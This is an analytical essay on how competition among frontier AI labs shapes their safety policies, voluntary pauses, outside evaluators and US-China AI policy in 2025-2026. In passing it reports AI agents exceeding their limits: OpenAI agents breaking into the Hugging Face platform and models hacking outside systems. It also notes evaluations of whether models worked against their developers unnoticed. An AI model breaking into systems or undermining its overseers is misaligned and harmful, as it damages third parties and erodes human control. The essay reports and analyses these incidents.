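Two leading AI companies have set out in their safety policies what they might do if a competitor took fewer precautions. These policies bear directly on the third step of the argument for instability, that competition rewards speed over caution. Later joint efforts to slow down test the fifth step, that nobody inside the competition can stop it.

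### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could, for instance, help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

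A further clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

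If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness does less additional harm. That is a reasonable argument for one exception, but if companies made five such changes and each raised the total risk by a tenth, the risk would rise by 61 percent. Being more careful than the least careful rival also becomes an easier standard to meet as the number of rivals grows. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

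The clause shows that OpenAI expected pressure to weaken its safeguards, but not that it gave in to that pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach the Critical level in hacking. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into the platform Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

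OpenAI paused even though competition gave it a reason to continue. Its own policy required it to halt at the Critical level, and the break-in had made carelessness embarrassing and legally risky. The pause therefore counts against a strict version of the third step, though it took a public failure to bring it about.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures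 on its own.

The company gives a collective action problem as its reason. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning, from one of the competitors, closely matches the third and fifth steps of the argument.

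Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with several that depend on its rivals. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines roughly as those that could fit two years of AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has a significant lead |
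| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To delay until it matches them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close and at least one lacks strong protections | No promise to delay |

The first promise resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong's model, where a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. The second is a promise to pace if everyone else does, as in a stag hunt. In the last situation, the one that worries people who expect instability, Anthropic remains free to continue. The second promise is also less likely to take effect when there are more competitors, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of getting that evidence about each of five competitors, it would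 have a 59 percent chance of getting it about all five.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. This distrust matters beyond Anthropic because rivals can coordinate their pace without an enforcer only if they believe one another, and a company that withdraws a promise once it becomes hard to keep makes the next promise less believable.

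Anthropic blamed competition, but it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was reacting to what it expected rivals to do. It also faced pressures besides competition. Keeping a promise to stop means giving up more as the dangerous threshold approaches and the business grows, even for a monopolist. Anthropic also found its fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for a technology that kept changing. In return for the flexibility, it promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and to seek outside reviews of them.

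### Competitors who ask for a common rule

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, said that their companies could not safely slow down alone.

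In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge could give developers the confidence in one another that a stag hunt requires. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

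On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. As the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic much like that of employees. He also wanted frontier companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the governments of the United States and other democracies. For agreements with rival states, he suggested four levels, from the easiest to the hardest:

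1. Ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Test models for dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves.
4. Substantially slow AI development as a whole, or pause it.

Within a day or so, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow. Altman promised the same access for evaluators. He said progress would still be rapid, but that slowing it somewhat would be worth it.

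Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see themselves as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even with that assurance. If the assurance would really lead them to slow down, they are in a stag hunt. The executives' statements are consistent with a stag hunt but are weak evidence for one, since an executive who planned to race regardless would also want competitors to slow down.

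Competition had been intense for years, so it cannot explain the timing. Martin points to changes in belief. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people in the industry, Anthropic had reported attempts to use its models for research that could help make biological weapons, and one of its researchers had just resigned with a warning about human extinction. Financial interests mostly favored the opposite course, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its sale because of safety concerns.

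Martin also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. History does not support this belief, which is the strong form of the second step. But it can still make developers race, because those who think a technology is inevitable see little to gain by holding back.

### Antitrust law and smaller competitors

Even if every American company wanted to slow down, a private agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay better products may be breaking it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. Safety concerns may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive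 bidding, even though it argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

Amodei therefore wanted the government to grant frontier companies antitrust waivers. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before working on safety. He was right about measures a company can take alone, since antitrust law does not forbid a company from slowing its own research. Companies may also ask Congress to impose a limit on all of them. The law mainly obstructs private agreements on speed, but companies would need such agreements if the government refused to impose a common rule.

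Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". He feared a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast everyone could advance. Smaller companies had already complained in August that Washington was keeping its rules for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

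The form of a slowdown would determine whether it protected the leaders. Fixed costs favour large companies. A mandatory $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earned $100 million. A speed limit that applied only near the frontier would instead help followers catch up. If it halved the leaders' pace for a year, a follower that started six months behind and kept its normal pace would draw level.

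Leading companies could still profit from a slowdown by spending less on research and keeping prices high, much as the pricing models profited by avoiding a price war. But some of Amodei's later proposals would cost Anthropic money. For example, he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed all the safety rules. Gomez's objection is strongest against limits that the companies negotiate among themselves. A legislature or regulator could set the same limits after hearing from smaller companies and the public.

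### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
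2. A separate team inside the company checks that those controls work and that staff correct any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord has no penalties for breaking it and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, safety requirements without a limit on speed leave most of the risk in place. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese company signed.

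Politics explains the accord's weakness at least as well as competition does. Several of the companies' leaders had asked for more, but Trump opposed new safety regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The companies may have some reason to comply, since the accord mentions that governments could later make its measures compulsory.

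Events that same day showed how strong the commercial incentives were. OpenAI announced several products that let AI act more independently, including a personal assistant. Basu also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If they did so to save time, this is a clear case of the third step, but they may instead have doubted the warnings. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic outlined a path to a valuation of over $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could threaten humanity's existence.

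### Steady releases and slower training

Customers saw little sign of a slowdown that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. But companies finish most of the work on a model well before they release it, so these dates are weak evidence of whether they changed course in September. Decisions about training and which models to withhold are better evidence.

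OpenAI made several such decisions. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say the pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also stopped giving frontier models live access to the internet during training. A developer concerned only with speed would not have made these decisions. Again, though, safety incidents preceded the restraint.

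Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the weaker policy did not immediately make the company less cautious.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced a further delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would start its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, in January 2027 instead of November. It wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if this work was not finished. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

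With the head-start advantage that Gan assumed, even a six-week delay would lower a lab's chance of beating two equal rivals from 33 to 31 percent. Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If that is true, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

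Sceptics doubt that the delay shows much restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had also disclosed one of over a month in its October filing for the share sale, where a false statement would have exposed it to lawsuits. The filing listed the cost of the delay as a risk to investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but this does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

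### Using a withheld model to build the next one

Withholding a model from the public does not necessarily slow the race, because its developer can use it to speed up its own research. The company may appear cautious while its private lead grows. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some thought training should stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

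Anthropic is testing a partial remedy. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Security and safety research is still allowed. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance, and would let a regulator extend the wait.

The length of a waiting period matters a lot. Suppose a company trains a new generation every 120 days, and each day of waiting delays the next generation by a day.

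| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 134 | 5.4 |
| 60 days | 180 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 210 | 3.5 |

The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could continue with older models during the wait. Companies would also have to separate capability research from safety research, and the two often overlap. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Without outside inspection, a company under pressure could classify borderline projects as safety work.

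OpenAI's leaders proposed a different common limit a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want shared standards that restrict how far AI can exceed human abilities, so that companies can take precautions without falling behind less careful rivals. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these standards.

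Companies would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests basing it on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore respect a limit based on perplexity and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI published its own values to help develop a shared measure, but outsiders cannot verify them.

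### Outside evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the four organisations can see some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

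Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the access Altman promised in September.

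After Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI promptly made the same promise, and competition may have encouraged it to do so. Companies compete for customers, staff and the trust of governments as well as for technical leadership, so a company can be embarrassed to lack precautions that a rival visibly takes. This pressure is likely to be strongest for precautions that outsiders can see and that take little time. It gives companies much less reason to adopt an expensive precaution that nobody outside would notice.

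Evaluators could also make a slowdown easier to agree on. Fudenberg and Koh suggested using them to reveal secret progress inside companies. Apollo and the others will assess safety, not whether companies are keeping to a limit on the pace of AI development, but a company that has already let outsiders in could more easily let them check that too.

### What Washington and Beijing have chosen to limit

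Trump has rejected a government-imposed slowdown. An executive order he signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but rules out compulsory licences or permits (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Three days later, he ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This discourages one kind of caution, because a company that refuses, say, certain military uses could lose business to a less scrupulous competitor.

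Rivalry with China is the most common of several explanations for this policy, and the White House says it does not want the United States to lose its lead. Martin cites a forecast that investment in AI could reach 2.5 percent of American output in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt the whole economy. A president might hesitate to restrain an industry that was driving growth even if there were no Chinese competitor. Basu adds that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

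The American and Chinese governments have been more willing to limit each other than themselves. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls may enlarge the American lead, but a larger lead makes AI safer only if the leading companies spend the extra time on safety. Commercial interests have also influenced the controls. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue.

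On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would face simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls might slow the spread of some technology, but they would not limit how fast Chinese companies develop it.

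The United States and China have occasionally talked about AI risks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the kind of agreement Amodei considers easiest, a ban on one narrow and plainly dangerous use, and it did not restrict AI development.

By summer 2026 the United States and China were building separate institutions. The United States sent only working-level officials to a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva in July, where they emphasised growth and adoption. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. The United States gathered its partners in Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned mainly with securing supplies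 of chips and minerals. None of the summits that Tanner and colleagues review produced a limit on the speed of AI development.

A common rule would not need every country's consent. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. An agreement between these two governments could cover nearly all of the largest training runs for now. The main obstacle is that neither government wants to limit itself, but that could change faster than the number of countries able to build frontier AI.

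### A discovery that two rivals kept secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that both companies would switch their own systems to newer, unaffected standards sooner than planned.

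The two strongest competitors in the industry cooperated on a serious danger though no law required it. Either could have tried to win attention by publishing first. But they lost little by keeping the attack secret, because they could still announce an impressive discovery, and publishing a way to break the internet's security would have harmed their own businesses and customers. Cooperation is much easier in such a case than when a company has to give up a profitable model or fall behind a rival.

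If either company had never looked for the weaknesses, the other would still have found them, so one company's restraint can achieve little alone. Developers elsewhere may soon have models that can find them too, because the best open-weight models trail the public frontier by only a few months. The companies' silence may therefore give defenders only a limited time to replace the vulnerable systems.
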